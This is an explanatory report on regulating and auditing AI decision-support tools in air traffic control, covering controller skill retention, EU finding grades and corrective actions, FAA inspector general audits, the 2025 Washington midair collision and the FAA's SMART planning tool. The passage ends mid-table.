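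The exercises must use as much traffic as controllers would face if the tool failed. Suppose a provider raises a sector's limit from 15 aircraft to 18 because the tool reduces workload. Controllers who can still handle 15 aircraft unaided have lost no skill, but they could not safely take over with 18 in the sector. The provider needs a way to reduce traffic before controllers become overloaded, or it should lower the limit.

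Regular work without the tool helps to maintain skill. Supervisors will naturally schedule it for quiet periods, so controllers also need simulator sessions to practice handling difficult traffic. The sessions take staff away from live traffic, and a provider that bought the tool because it was short of controllers may be tempted to cancel them.

### Using override logs against staff

The logs that help an auditor check human control also record how each controller works. A manager could use them to rank staff, but a controller who overrides 6 per cent of recommendations when colleagues override 2 per cent may be the most careful of the group or the least competent. Controllers who feared being ranked would also change their decisions, so the log would no longer reflect their own judgement.

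Accepting a recommendation can also count against a controller. After an accident, the log will record that the controller clicked "accept", and the mistake will look obvious in hindsight. Results from seeded-error tests can make the judgement fairer. If 40 per cent of qualified controllers accept the same wrong recommendation in a simulator, the provider should look for the cause in the tool, the display or the workload before blaming the controller who accepted it on shift.

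A complete ban on identifying individuals would prevent the provider from helping the controller who missed all five planted errors. As a compromise, the provider could remove names from the data that managers and auditors see, and let a small group, including a union representative, identify a controller to offer training. It could discipline controllers only for deliberate or reckless conduct, and prove such cases from other evidence where it can. It should agree on these rules with staff before the tool starts logging, because controllers who have already learned to protect themselves from the log will be slow to believe a later promise.

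## What happens after a check finds a failure

Suppose an auditor from the authority compares the conflict-detection tool in a control room with the version in its test report and finds that their digital fingerprints differ. The supplier installed an update three weeks ago, and the provider neither notified the authority nor assessed the change. Although controllers have noticed nothing wrong, the provider must still deal with both the untested version and whatever allowed the supplier to install it.

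### Grading the finding

Under EU law, the auditor must support a finding with evidence and name the requirement that the provider failed to meet. Contracts, test results, training records and internal audits can serve as evidence, according to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATM/ANS.AR* (2017). Here, the two fingerprints and the missing notification would be enough evidence.

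The authority then grades the finding under ATM/ANS.AR.C.050, part of Regulation 2017/373. The current wording comes largely from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1771* (2023):

- A level 1 finding is a serious failure to comply that poses a significant risk to flight safety or otherwise calls into question whether the provider can continue operating.
- A level 2 finding is any other failure to comply with the law, the provider's own procedures and manuals, or the terms of its certificate.
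- An observation records something that falls short of a finding but that future audit teams should look at.

Some failures are always level 1: running a service in a way that introduces a significant risk to flight safety, obtaining or keeping a certificate with falsified documents, misusing the certificate, and having no accountable manager. A provider that used a falsified test report to keep its certificate would receive a level 1 finding even if the tool turned out to be harmless.

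The unnotified update would probably be level 2 if the new version works as well as the old one, and level 1 if it misses many more conflicts. Nobody knows which on the day of the audit, because nobody has tested the new version. The rule gives no method for grading an unknown risk. The cautious course is to treat the update as serious until the provider restores the tested version or shows that the new one is safe.

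### Containment, cause and deadline

After a level 1 finding, the authority must act immediately. It may limit, suspend or revoke all or part of the provider's certificate until the provider has corrected the failure, but it must keep the service running as long as safety allows. Revoking the whole certificate of a country's main provider could close most of its airspace, so a ban on one tool or a cap on traffic is more realistic. The authority may also let a service continue while the provider corrects the failure if immediate precautions leave little or no extra risk. Restoring the tested version of the tool could be such a precaution.

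Under the European Commission's rule ATM/ANS.OR.A.055, the provider must then identify the root cause, write a corrective action plan that the authority approves, and demonstrate within the agreed time that it has carried out the plan.

Restoring the tested version takes perhaps an hour but leaves the cause in place. If the contract lets the supplier install updates remotely, the supplier can replace that version again. The CAA's *Findings and observations*, British guidance for aircraft designers and manufacturers, calls for a plan to correct the immediate problem and address its causes. An air traffic provider could do the same by blocking remote installation and requiring a named engineer to approve each new version, since a reminder to the supplier would not be enough.

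Under the European rules, the authority gives an air traffic provider a period that suits the problem to correct a level 2 finding, rather than a fixed number of days. EASA is stricter with companies that supply aeronautical databases. They initially get 21 working days for a level 1 finding and at most three months for a level 2 finding, though the authority can extend both.

If an air traffic provider misses the deadline for correcting a level 2 finding, the authority "may" raise the finding to level 1. Under the CAA's *ARO.GEN.350 Findings and corrective actions*, an overdue finding against a British aircraft operator "shall" become level 1. The flexible rule suits a correction that needs months of new traffic data, but it also lets a provider get repeated extensions. EASA advises authorities to extend a deadline only if the provider has a satisfactory plan. Authorities should also check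 that the temporary precautions are still working, because a long extension is much less dangerous if the faulty function is switched off.

Providers have other reasons to finish corrections on time. EASA's guidance mentions fines, which depend on the nature of the findings, how often they recur and how far the provider has corrected them. A provider is also ineligible for a longer interval between audits if it has received a level 1 finding or missed a corrective deadline in the previous 24 months. This rule gives providers a reason to correct problems quickly, but also to argue that a serious finding is only level 2.

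If an unsafe condition needs immediate action, the authority must issue a safety directive that names the affected system, the required actions and the time limit. It can send one directive to several providers, which would be useful if they all used the same faulty model. Within a month, it must also send a copy to EASA and any other authorities concerned.

### Proving that the correction worked

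A signed new procedure proves that the provider did what it promised, but not that the problem is fixed. Suppose the supplier installed three of its last 12 updates without notice. If the procedure changed nothing, each new update would still have a 75 per cent chance of being installed with notice, and the chance of ten in a row would be about 5.6 per cent. The provider would need 11 in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent, which would take almost a year with monthly updates.

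Asking the supplier to try installing an unapproved software version on a test system can provide some early evidence. If the system blocks the installation, the technical part of the correction works. Staff might still bypass the block when they are in a hurry, so a compliance officer should check the installation records again a few months later. The officer could mark the corrective action as complete once the block is in place, but close the finding only after the later check.

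### The American process

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization (ATO) handles most findings internally. A facility responds to the quality control team that checked it, within a week for the most serious findings. The Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service (AOV) can demand a corrective action plan, much as a European authority does after a level 2 finding. AOV can also order the ATO to stop a procedure because of a significant unsafe condition, which is the nearest equivalent to European action after a level 1 finding.

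AOV can impose fewer penalties than a European authority can. The ATO is part of the FAA and has no European-style certificate for AOV to suspend, and a fine would only move money within the government. If the ATO resisted an order, the dispute would go to the FAA Administrator, to whom both answer.

### Who can recommend, require and stop

The people and organizations that find failures often lack the power to correct them. The table shows what each can do about a faulty AI tool.

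| | Recommend a correction | Require a correction | Stop the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal compliance officer | Yes, to the accountable manager | Only as far as the provider's procedures allow | No |
| Accountable manager | Yes | Yes, from anyone in the provider | Yes |
| Audit committee | Yes, to management and the board | Through the board | Through the board |
| Authority | Yes | Yes, through a corrective action plan or safety directive | Yes, by restricting or prohibiting its use |
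| Inspector general | Yes, usually in public | No | No |
| Accident investigator | Yes, usually in public | No | No |

Supervisors can switch a tool off faster than anyone else in the table, but only for their own operation. The accountable manager can withdraw it everywhere and also controls the money for a lasting fix. Inspectors general and accident investigators are freer to criticise the provider and the authority, but they rely on others to carry out their recommendations. After the Washington collision, for example, the NTSB could recommend better conflict alerts but could not order the FAA to install them.

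A recommendation is harder to ignore when the public can see whether anyone has answered it. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes how the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security sent letters in December, February and March asking for a written response to a classified report on the Transportation Security Administration, along with supporting documents, and received no answer to any of them. Because the report was classified, the inspector general could not put pressure on the department by publishing it.

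Giving inspectors general the power to order corrections would solve that problem, but they would then have to audit the results of their own orders. It would be better to require agencies to respond to recommendations by a deadline and, where secrecy rules allow, explain publicly why they rejected or delayed any of them.

### The 2026 audit of FAA security controls

The Transportation Department's inspector general made recommendations in an April 2026 audit of security controls on 45 FAA computer systems that support air traffic control. The FAA rates these systems "high-impact" because a security failure could cause severe or catastrophic harm. The audit was not about AI, but an AI tool that takes data from an insecure system can give bad advice even if its model is sound.

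In a 2021 audit, DOT OIG found that until recently the ATO had rated all its systems as low or moderate impact, including many that provided safety-critical services. The FAA agreed to all six of the audit's recommendations, but two were still open in March 2026. By then the FAA had moved 45 systems into the high-impact category, so DOT OIG decided to check whether it had applied the stricter controls that category requires.

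The inspector general's staff used documents and interviews to compare the FAA's records with a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). HSToday's *OIG* reports that the FAA had chosen the controls for 15 of the 45 systems from an outdated edition of the catalogue, and that the FAA had not fully implemented 1,836 (11.3 per cent) of the 16,245 required controls, an average of about 41 per system.

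The records were unreliable. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Falls Short on Securing 45 Critical Systems, OIG Says*, 38 of the 45 systems lacked up-to-date documentation, and the FAA had marked some controls as implemented although they did not meet the requirements. The 11.3 per cent figure comes from these records, so the true share could be higher, or lower if staff had installed some controls without updating the files.

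The FAA also used its own tool to record weaknesses and copied them by hand into the department's official system, which caused delays. All the automation, communication, navigation and weather systems, and 14 of the 17 surveillance systems, had weaknesses that the FAA had not reported, tracked and mitigated in the official system. The department therefore could not see whether several systems shared the same weakness.

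Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General finds weaknesses with FAA's security controls for high-impact systems* gives the four recommendations in detail. The FAA should:

1. identify the controls it has not selected and implemented, analyse the risk of leaving them out, and write plans with milestones
2. bring the security documents for each system up to date
3. make sure that every weakness in its own tracking tool also appears in the department's official system
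4. update and track its work on controls that are missing or failed assessment, and record their status accurately.

(The FAA's tracking tool is called SMART, but it has nothing to do with the traffic planning tool of the same name.)

The FAA accepted all four recommendations and promised to implement them fully by 31 December 2026, according to FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds*. The agency blamed the gaps on limited funding, technical constraints and the complexity of its operations, and said many older systems would need major modifications or replacement.

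The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, rejected this explanation. Its *Audit Finds Federal Aviation Administration Delinquent in Cybersecurity Practices* (2026) points out that the FAA was using outdated standards as well as failing to install new controls. This is a fair criticism of the paperwork, since the FAA can choose controls from the current catalogue without new radars. The FAA's explanation is more convincing for controls that old equipment cannot support.

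Meeting the December deadline would not necessarily make the systems secure. The first recommendation is for an analysis and a plan, and the fourth is mainly for the FAA to track its work. The FAA could satisfy both while many of the 1,836 controls were still missing. A reader who learns in January that the FAA has closed all four recommendations would still need to know how many controls it has installed.

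DOT OIG opens a recommendation on the day it publishes the audit. The recommendation is "unresolved" until the inspector general and the agency agree on what to do. It is then "resolved" but stays open while the agency does it, so a "resolved" recommendation may describe a problem that nobody has corrected yet. The inspector general closes the recommendation only after receiving enough evidence that the agency took the agreed action.

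On 31 March 2026 the office had 628 open recommendations across the department, from reports dating back to June 2014. There were 182 of these reports. The office had made 119 new recommendations in the previous six months, and at that rate it would take more than two and a half years to make 628. Some of the open recommendations are recent and not yet due, so the total does not show how many are late. But an agency can agree with a recommendation and still leave it open for years, as the FAA did after the 2021 audit.

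### Missed conflicts after an airspace redesign

A provider's own monitoring can also reveal a failure. Suppose a provider moves the arrival route for a large airport, so that aircraft descend through high-altitude airspace where traffic used to fly level. Its conflict-detection tool has an approved limit of one missed conflict in 1,000. The affected sectors have 500 conflicts a week, so the provider expects about three misses in six weeks, but it counts 12. If the tool still missed one conflict in 1,000, the chance of 12 or more misses would be about one in 14,000.

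An analyst sorts the misses by location:

| | Conflicts | Missed by the tool | Misses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrival route | 300 | 9 | 30 |
| Everywhere else | 2,700 | 3 | 1.1 |
| All sectors | 3,000 | 12 | 4 |

The new route is clearly the main problem. Performance elsewhere looks much as it did before, but three misses in 2,700 could also come from a true rate as high as about 2.9 per 1,000, so the provider should keep watching the other sectors.

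The provider should warn controllers at once, report the problem to the authority if it may have endangered safety, and look for the cause. The model probably learned to expect level flight in that area. But the redesign was a change to the provider's functional system, so the provider should have checked its effect on the tool before moving the route. If the safety assessment for the redesign never mentioned the tool, retraining the model would not fix the root cause. The provider would also have to change its assessment procedure so that the next redesign includes a check of every tool that depends on traffic patterns.

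#### Restricting, reverting or retraining

Restricting the tool is usually the fastest way to contain a local problem. The provider can exclude the new route from the tool's operational domain and have controllers look for conflicts there themselves. The display must mark the excluded area clearly.

Reverting to an earlier model works well when an update caused the fault and the provider has kept the old version. It would not help here, because the earlier model also learned from the old routes. The provider could restore the old arrival route instead, but it would have to give notice to airlines and neighbouring control centres and assess that change too.

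Retraining could give the model the examples it lacks, but it is slow because the new route produces only about 50 conflicts a week. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a retrained model misses no more than one in 1,000 there, the provider would need 3,000 conflicts without a miss, which would take 60 weeks. A six-week trial across all the sectors would also include 3,000 conflicts, but only 300 would be on the new route. Even if the model missed none of them, its miss rate there could still be as high as 1 per cent. To decide sooner, the provider would need simulated traffic and measurements of the model's prediction errors.

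The retrained model would also need its own safety assessment. Regulation 2017/373 does not mention retraining, but it counts software as part of the functional system, and retraining can change the tool's behaviour in every sector. A model that has learned to handle descending aircraft might miss conflicts between aircraft in level flight that the old version caught. The provider therefore has to test it on both the new and the old kinds of traffic, and go through the same notification and possible review as it did for the original tool.

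The EU's equipment rules also apply to the modified tool, and the provider must verify it with on-site tests. If the provider installs it without the required certificate or other document, the authority must restrict or prohibit its use.

Providers may object that a full assessment delays the correction of a known danger. EASA's guidance allows an authority not to review routine changes that the provider has repeatedly made safely, and to approve in advance a procedure for urgent changes. A first retraining after a failure is not routine. The urgent procedure is better suited to restricting the tool or switching it off, because staff can prepare and practise those steps, while nobody can know in advance how a retrained model will behave. If the restriction controls the danger, the provider has time to test the new model properly. The authority should extend the deadline if necessary, so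 that the provider is not tempted to install the model early.

#### When withdrawal is more dangerous

Withdrawing the tool everywhere may not be the safest choice, because controllers who have relied on it for years may be worse at finding conflicts alone. The table shows how many conflicts neither the tool nor the controllers would notice in six weeks, depending on how well controllers work without the tool. It assumes that controllers notice 80 per cent of the conflicts the tool misses.

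| | Controllers alone overlook 2 in 1,000 | Controllers alone overlook 10 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the tool on everywhere | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Switch it off for the new route | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Withdraw it everywhere | 6 | 30 |

If controllers have kept their skills, restricting the tool halves the number of overlooked conflicts, while withdrawing it completely more than doubles the number. If they have lost much of their skill, even restricting the tool increases the number. On the new route, the tool misses 3 per cent of conflicts and controllers overlook a fifth of those, so six in 1,000 conflicts go unnoticed. Switching the tool off there helps only if controllers working alone would overlook fewer than six in 1,000. The provider can estimate how many they would overlook only if it regularly tests controllers without the tool.

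These figures leave out later alarms and the pilots' own actions, which would prevent most overlooked conflicts from becoming collisions. Controllers who know about the fault may also catch more than 80 per cent of the misses on the new route, which would make it safer to leave the tool on for a short time.

Reducing traffic first makes it safer to withdraw the tool. If the provider raised a sector's traffic limit when it introduced the tool, it should restore the old limit before switching the tool off. Flow managers can hold flights on the ground, but aircraft already in the air will keep arriving, so the reduction may take hours. It is best to withdraw the tool at a quiet time with extra staff on duty.

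If an AI tool starts showing aircraft in the wrong place, the supervisor may have to switch it off immediately, even when the sector is full. European rules require providers to have contingency plans for serious disruptions to their services, and a provider that depends on an AI tool should practise losing it suddenly, in the simulator at full traffic. The authority can ask to see the results before it approves the tool, when a refusal would not yet disrupt operations.

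## Why safety checks did not prevent the 2025 Washington collision

The January 2025 collision near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport did not involve AI, but it is a good test of what compliance checks can reveal. FAA teams had checked the control tower several times, most recently about two months before the collision, and the agency had years of data on close encounters between helicopters and airliners there.

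On the evening of 29 January, an army helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on Route 4, a charted helicopter path. A regional jet was descending across the river towards runway 33. The helicopter crew twice told the controller that they had the jet in sight and would keep clear of it, but they had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the route's 200-foot ceiling, killing all 67 people on board.

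The NTSB named the FAA first in its statement of probable cause. The FAA had put a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The NTSB also attributed the collision to the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's workload, and the Army's failure to make sure pilots understood the errors in their altimeters.

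The air traffic system also relied too heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. Controllers at Washington otherwise had to keep helicopters and airliners 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically, but no minimum distance applied under visual separation. A helicopter at 200 feet over the river's east bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33, and closer if the helicopter strayed west.

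### What the compliance checks found

The NTSB report describes four external compliance verifications at the Washington tower.

| Date | What the team recorded |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | Staff combined the helicopter position with another, or separated them again, without the required log entry. Controllers often shortened the standard radio phrases. |
| June 2022 | The team found 33 non-compliant items within a day, including faults in radio phrases, visual separation and training records. |
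| June 2023 | Helicopters flew close to the final approach path and beneath it. In many cases the controller told neither crew about the other aircraft. |
| November 2024 | A controller sometimes told arriving pilots that a helicopter had them in sight before its crew had said so. |

In 2022 the team leader and the tower's managers suspended the external check and turned it into an internal one, so that the team could help the tower back into compliance. A specialist on the team testified that he had never before seen so many failures or stopped a check because of them. The help was probably useful, but the change replaced an outside judgement of the tower with a self-assessment when the results were at their worst.

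The teams came close to identifying the hazard. In 2023 they saw helicopters under the approach path, and in 2024 they heard a controller assume that helicopter crews would spot the jets. But they recorded both as departures from procedure, which a tower can correct by retraining controllers to use the right words at the right time. The tower's operations manager testified that checks after 2022 showed "great improvement across the board".

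Controllers still had the same reasons to take shortcuts. Airlines bunched their flights, and the radar facility routinely sent arrivals to the tower closer together than the tower had requested. Controllers had to "make it work", as the manager put it, and they did so by using visual separation. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's Air Traffic Organization (ATO) failed to recognise the check results as signs of problems with traffic volume and flow.

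In 2023 the tower changed its own procedures so that supervisors no longer had to record when and why they combined the helicopter position with the one that handles airliners. There is no evidence that the tower did this to avoid another finding about missing log entries, but afterwards a supervisor who wrote nothing down complied with the procedures. On the night of the accident, the supervisor kept the positions combined although enough staff were available to separate them. The NTSB found that this increased the controller's workload and impaired his performance.

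### How the safety management system was meant to work

Besides compliance checks, the ATO had a safety management system meant to find and correct new hazards. That system could have brought Route 4 to the ATO's attention in several ways.

One safety check was the annual review that an FAA order required for every helicopter route chart. The FAA could not give investigators any record of such reviews for the Washington chart.

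Another safety check was a formal risk assessment. ATO officials said that a change to the airspace system or an existing safety issue triggers one. The structure of the Washington routes had hardly changed since the FAA published the first chart in 1986, while airline traffic around them grew and the mix of aircraft changed. This resembles drift in an AI tool, where conditions change around a tool that stays the same.

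The tower's controllers formed a working group in 2013, the year a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided, and proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. Investigators found no written record of the request or any reply. Helicopter operators also raised concerns about known conflict areas, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

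In 2022 the group made a more modest request, asking the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The charting office refused because hotspots were for ground movements and did not fit the specification for that type of chart. The office applied its specification correctly, but its refusal left pilots without the warning.

### What the data showed

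After the collision, the FAA's data-sharing programme counted close encounters between commercial aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. It found 15,214 encounters between October 2021 and December 2024 in which the aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The NTSB report includes these counts and several others.

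| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within one nautical mile and 400 feet | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214, or 390 a month |
| Within 1,500 feet and 200 feet | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85, or about two a month |
| Within 500 feet, with the helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Encounters flagged automatically for review | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874, or 24 a month |
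| Pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | About 18 a year |

The largest figure is equivalent to about one encounter for every 62 of the 944,179 commercial flights into and out of the airport in that period. All of these encounters were closer than the ordinary minimum, but the count comes from radar data, which do not show whether visual separation was in use. Many may have been routine passes in which the helicopter pilot was watching the jet. Without the same count for other airports, it is hard to say how unusual Washington was.

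The 85 closest encounters, which all happened while the aeroplane was arriving, are harder to dismiss. A jet approaching at 140 knots covers 1,500 feet in about six seconds, so a pilot watching the wrong aircraft would have had almost no time to correct the mistake.

The pattern was less clear before the crash than it looks now, since the analysts who later counted these encounters already knew what to look for. At the time, the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. Its national monitoring combined all the traffic at each airport, without analyzing local helicopters separately, and did not identify Washington as an outlier. But the FAA already had the radar data, and its controllers had told it where to look for close encounters.

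### Why the collision-avoidance figures were misleading

Washington looked safer than average by one indicator, the rate of resolution advisories. An airliner's collision-avoidance system first alerts the pilot to nearby traffic, then issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend, if the danger grows. Between February 2020 and February 2025, there were 13.9 of these advisories per 10,000 flights near Washington, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of the 257 that the FAA tracked.

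However, the system does not issue resolution advisories to a descending aircraft less than 900 feet above the ground, because it would give too many false alarms there. On a normal approach, a jet is below that height for nearly three nautical miles before landing. A helicopter that kept to Route 4's ceiling of 200 feet would be at least 700 feet below any descending jet that could still receive an advisory. The indicator could therefore barely detect the kind of conflict that the route created. On the night of the accident, the jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision but received no order to climb.

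The same cut-off applies at every airport, but it probably hid a larger share of the conflicts at Washington than at most others because Washington's helicopter routes were unusually low. On the FAA's other helicopter charts, the few routes with a recommended altitude were nearly all above 1,000 feet, with some in Los Angeles as the main exception.

Airline data from 2021 to 2024 recorded 78 resolution advisories caused by helicopters near Washington and 5,328 traffic announcements, the system's milder warning. The true number of announcements was higher, because about half the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them in the airlines' data programmes. In more than half of the 78 cases, the helicopter may have been above its permitted altitude, as one would expect if helicopters flying lower rarely triggered an advisory.

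The cut-off also affected what pilots reported. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, required its pilots to report resolution advisories but not traffic announcements, so they had no duty to report a conflict below 900 feet. A provider that monitors an AI tool could make a similar mistake. It should identify the conditions in which each indicator cannot register a failure, and measure performance there in another way.

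### Why reviews of close encounters led to so little

ARIA, the ATO's automated system for spotting danger even in compliant operations, flagged 874 encounters around Washington for human review. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. The FAA's definition of the term includes any incident in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could have collided.

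According to the NTSB, the reviewers concentrated on regulatory compliance rather than risk. If a helicopter pilot reported the jet in sight and the controller correctly approved visual separation, a reviewer checking compliance had little to record. Reviewers did not normally look up voluntary reports, and a regional safety manager acknowledged that two reviewers might judge the chance of a collision differently. The automated system worked, but reviewers used its output for a narrower purpose than it was built for. Reviewers who receive alerts from a monitor on an AI tool could also focus on compliance rather than risk.

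The FAA had designed a fuller analysis, called a barrier analysis review. It combines individual encounters with pooled data to help a facility see where its risk is concentrated and what raises or lowers it. The agency introduced the process in 2022 and stopped it after three months to revise it. In January 2026 it was still testing the revised version in limited areas and had no date for national use.

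Nobody can know whether this analysis would have exposed the danger of Route 4. Analysts might have approved the route again if they assumed that pilots who report traffic in sight have found the right aircraft. But they would at least have had to consider how well visual separation prevented collisions, which the compliance reviews did not require.

Some of the evidence may never have reached a reviewer. A quality control specialist who worked at the tower from 2018 to 2022 told investigators that losses of separation were common and mostly went unreported. She said managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad". She said she suffered retaliation for raising safety problems and eventually took another job in the FAA. Some other ATO staff feared retaliation, and some people agreed to speak to investigators only because they had retired or were about to.

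However, controllers said they felt comfortable reporting concerns, and staff filed 520 confidential reports about the airport between January 2011 and August 2023. The operations manager called the tower's safety culture "robust". These accounts may be compatible with the earlier evidence, because a confidential report protects the person who files it, while a mandatory report of lost separation counts against the facility. Controllers could have filed confidential reports freely while managers discouraged mandatory ones. The specialist's account alone could not establish how many events went unreported, but the NTSB concluded from this and other evidence that ATO management had eroded the organisation's safety culture.

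### Whether following the rules makes an operation safe

The collision supports the argument that compliance with the rules does not prove safety. FAA rules set no minimum distance for visual separation. The criteria for helicopter routes mentioned wake turbulence and restricted airspace, but did not require a route to stay clear of a runway's approach path. A helicopter could fly Route 4 at its permitted height and pass about 75 feet beneath an airliner. A compliance team would have had nothing to record as long as the pilot had seen the airliner and the controller had followed the procedure. The ATO's acting deputy head acknowledged at the NTSB's hearing that compliance monitoring had missed the dependence on visual separation.

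Similarly, Army records show that in November 2024 inspectors rated safety management in the helicopter's battalion as 94 per cent compliant. But the battalion had no programme for analysing flight data, so it did not know how often its crews flew too high. Its pilots had filed no hazard reports about the Washington routes.

A defender of compliance checks could reply that the real trouble was too little compliance and too few rules. There is a good deal of evidence for this:

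- The FAA could not show that it had done the annual route reviews its own order required.
- Of 523 helicopter flights along the stretch of Route 4 that includes the collision site, 260 exceeded the altitude limit at some point in the 13 months to the end of January 2025. The Army's agreement with the tower required its crews to keep to the published altitudes.
- Defense Department policy required the Army to run the flight data programme that the battalion lacked, so the 94 per cent score missed a failure to comply as well as a hazard.
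- The controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter, and issued neither crew a standard safety alert. The NTSB found that such an alert could have let either crew avoid the collision.

A rule that kept helicopter routes vertically clear of approach paths would also have made Route 4 itself a finding.

The reply is a strong account of that night, because following the existing rules might have prevented the collision at several points, but it is a weaker account of the hazard. A helicopter that obeyed the ceiling would still have had only about 75 feet of clearance. Visual separation depends on eyesight, which has limits even when pilots are diligent. Research cited by the NTSB estimates that when two aircraft close at 120 knots in daylight, a pilot has only an 85 per cent chance of having seen the other aircraft by 12 seconds before impact.

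The annual reviews might not have exposed the hazard either. Their stated purpose was to confirm that a chart was accurate and still useful, and a reviewer could have confirmed both without measuring the distance to the approach path. The NTSB concluded only that the reviews would have provided an opportunity to identify the risk. Better rules also depend on someone first recognising the danger. The controllers had recognised it by 2013, through safety work that went beyond existing requirements.

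The record therefore supports a limited form of the first argument. Compliance checks could not show that the route was safe. They did produce evidence that it was dangerous, but the ATO treated that evidence as a list of separate faults. With the European duty to judge whether procedures are adequate, the team could have faulted the route as well as the controllers in its 2023 finding.

People already knew about the hazard, though, so finding it would not have been enough. The specialist who took part in the 2022 check told the tower's manager that he was worried about the helicopter routes. The manager could propose a change, but only a regional director could approve one. Compliance procedures have an advantage here because a formal finding has an owner and a deadline and stays open until someone answers it, whereas the controllers' proposal to move Route 4 left no trace in the files.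 A provider could treat serious safety concerns the same way, even when nobody has broken a rule, and send each one to someone with the power to act.

### What the NTSB recommended and how the FAA has responded

Some of the NTSB's recommendations would add rules or enforce existing ones. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make sure annual route reviews take place, require helicopter routes to be vertically clear of approach and departure paths, and have supervisors log why they combine certain positions.

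Other recommendations concern what the FAA does with evidence of risk. The NTSB asked it to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters, which would let outsiders notice a pattern that the ATO had missed. The definition will need care, because if it set a single distance, reviewers might ignore everything just outside it. The FAA should also tell operators promptly when their aircraft are involved in a near collision or trigger a resolution advisory. One helicopter operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned it had been involved in such events.

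Two recommendations bring in people from outside the ATO. The NTSB asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit safety management and data sharing at all air traffic facilities, and to publish the results. It asked the department to work with the FAA on an independent panel to review the ATO's safety culture.

The FAA acted quickly on the route itself. It closed the airspace to most helicopters after the accident and removed the relevant part of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025, which the NTSB said went further than it had asked. The FAA also used proximity data to look for conflicts on helicopter routes nationwide, but that study left out Washington. The FAA said it had analyzed Washington separately, but the NTSB had not received that analysis when it completed its report in January 2026.

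Progress on the wider list of recommendations has been slower. In September 2026, the NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 new recommendations as unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast. Homendy, the NTSB's chair, said the equipment could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision. In July, the Board had already urged Congress to reconcile competing House and Senate safety bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

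J. Todd Inman, another Board member, disagreed about priorities in a statement attached to the NTSB report. He supports the equipment but wants the FAA to first fix the organisational problems that contributed to the accident. He expects the equipment to take years, and points out that railways took until 2020 to install a safety system that Congress had ordered in 2008.

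## How the FAA introduced its SMART traffic planning tool

Less than 20 months after the collision over the Potomac, the FAA began using an AI planning tool for flights around Washington. The tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), recommends changes to routes and departure times. Seven weeks later the FAA extended it to the whole country, although lawmakers had asked for a pause until they could see how the agency had tested it. The FAA's main answer is that its staff make the decisions and the software only advises them.

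### What SMART does

SMART combines about 200 data streams in one cloud-based platform. They include weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, according to General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026). The software compares expected traffic with what airports and airspace can handle, shows where congestion is likely, and recommends ways to avoid it. FAA staff then consider whether to pass each recommendation on.

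Suppose storms will cut a sector's capacity from 15 aircraft to 12 at five o'clock, when airlines have scheduled 14. SMART might recommend that two of the flights leave 20 minutes later. A traffic manager could accept that, pick two other flights, or wait for a newer weather forecast.

The FAA says that SMART identifies "potential conflicts before they occur". It seems to mean too many flights in the same place at the same time, since its Administrator, Bryan Bedford, spoke of "thousands of scheduling conflicts" when he announced the contract. Controllers use "conflict" for two aircraft that will come too close. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems, and states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. SMART would be a Level 1B tool in EASA's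 classification.

A planning tool can still affect safety. At Washington National, bunched arrivals had pushed controllers towards visual separation for years before the collision. A forecast that leads to too much traffic in a busy sector could put similar pressure on controllers, and a good forecast could reduce it.

### The contract and the rollout

The FAA awarded the contract to Air Space Intelligence on 22 June 2026. It is worth $875 million over 12 years, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). The $875 million pays for both SMART and Flow Management Data and Services, which the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes as the new technological backbone of the Command Center. SMART is an enhancement within that system.

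Staff started using SMART only 91 days after the award, but Air Space Intelligence was not starting from scratch, since it already sold its technology to airlines. Alaska Airlines uses an AI tool to help its dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights, and Bret Peyton of the airline called it "a decision-making aid" in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). Sceptics quoted by OPB doubted that the technology would scale to the whole national airspace. An airline's dispatchers plan for one company, while FAA traffic managers must divide limited capacity among competing airlines. Alaska's experience is therefore some evidence that such software is useful in daily work, but only weak evidence that its recommendations for national traffic will be sound.

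| Date in 2026 | Days since launch | Event |
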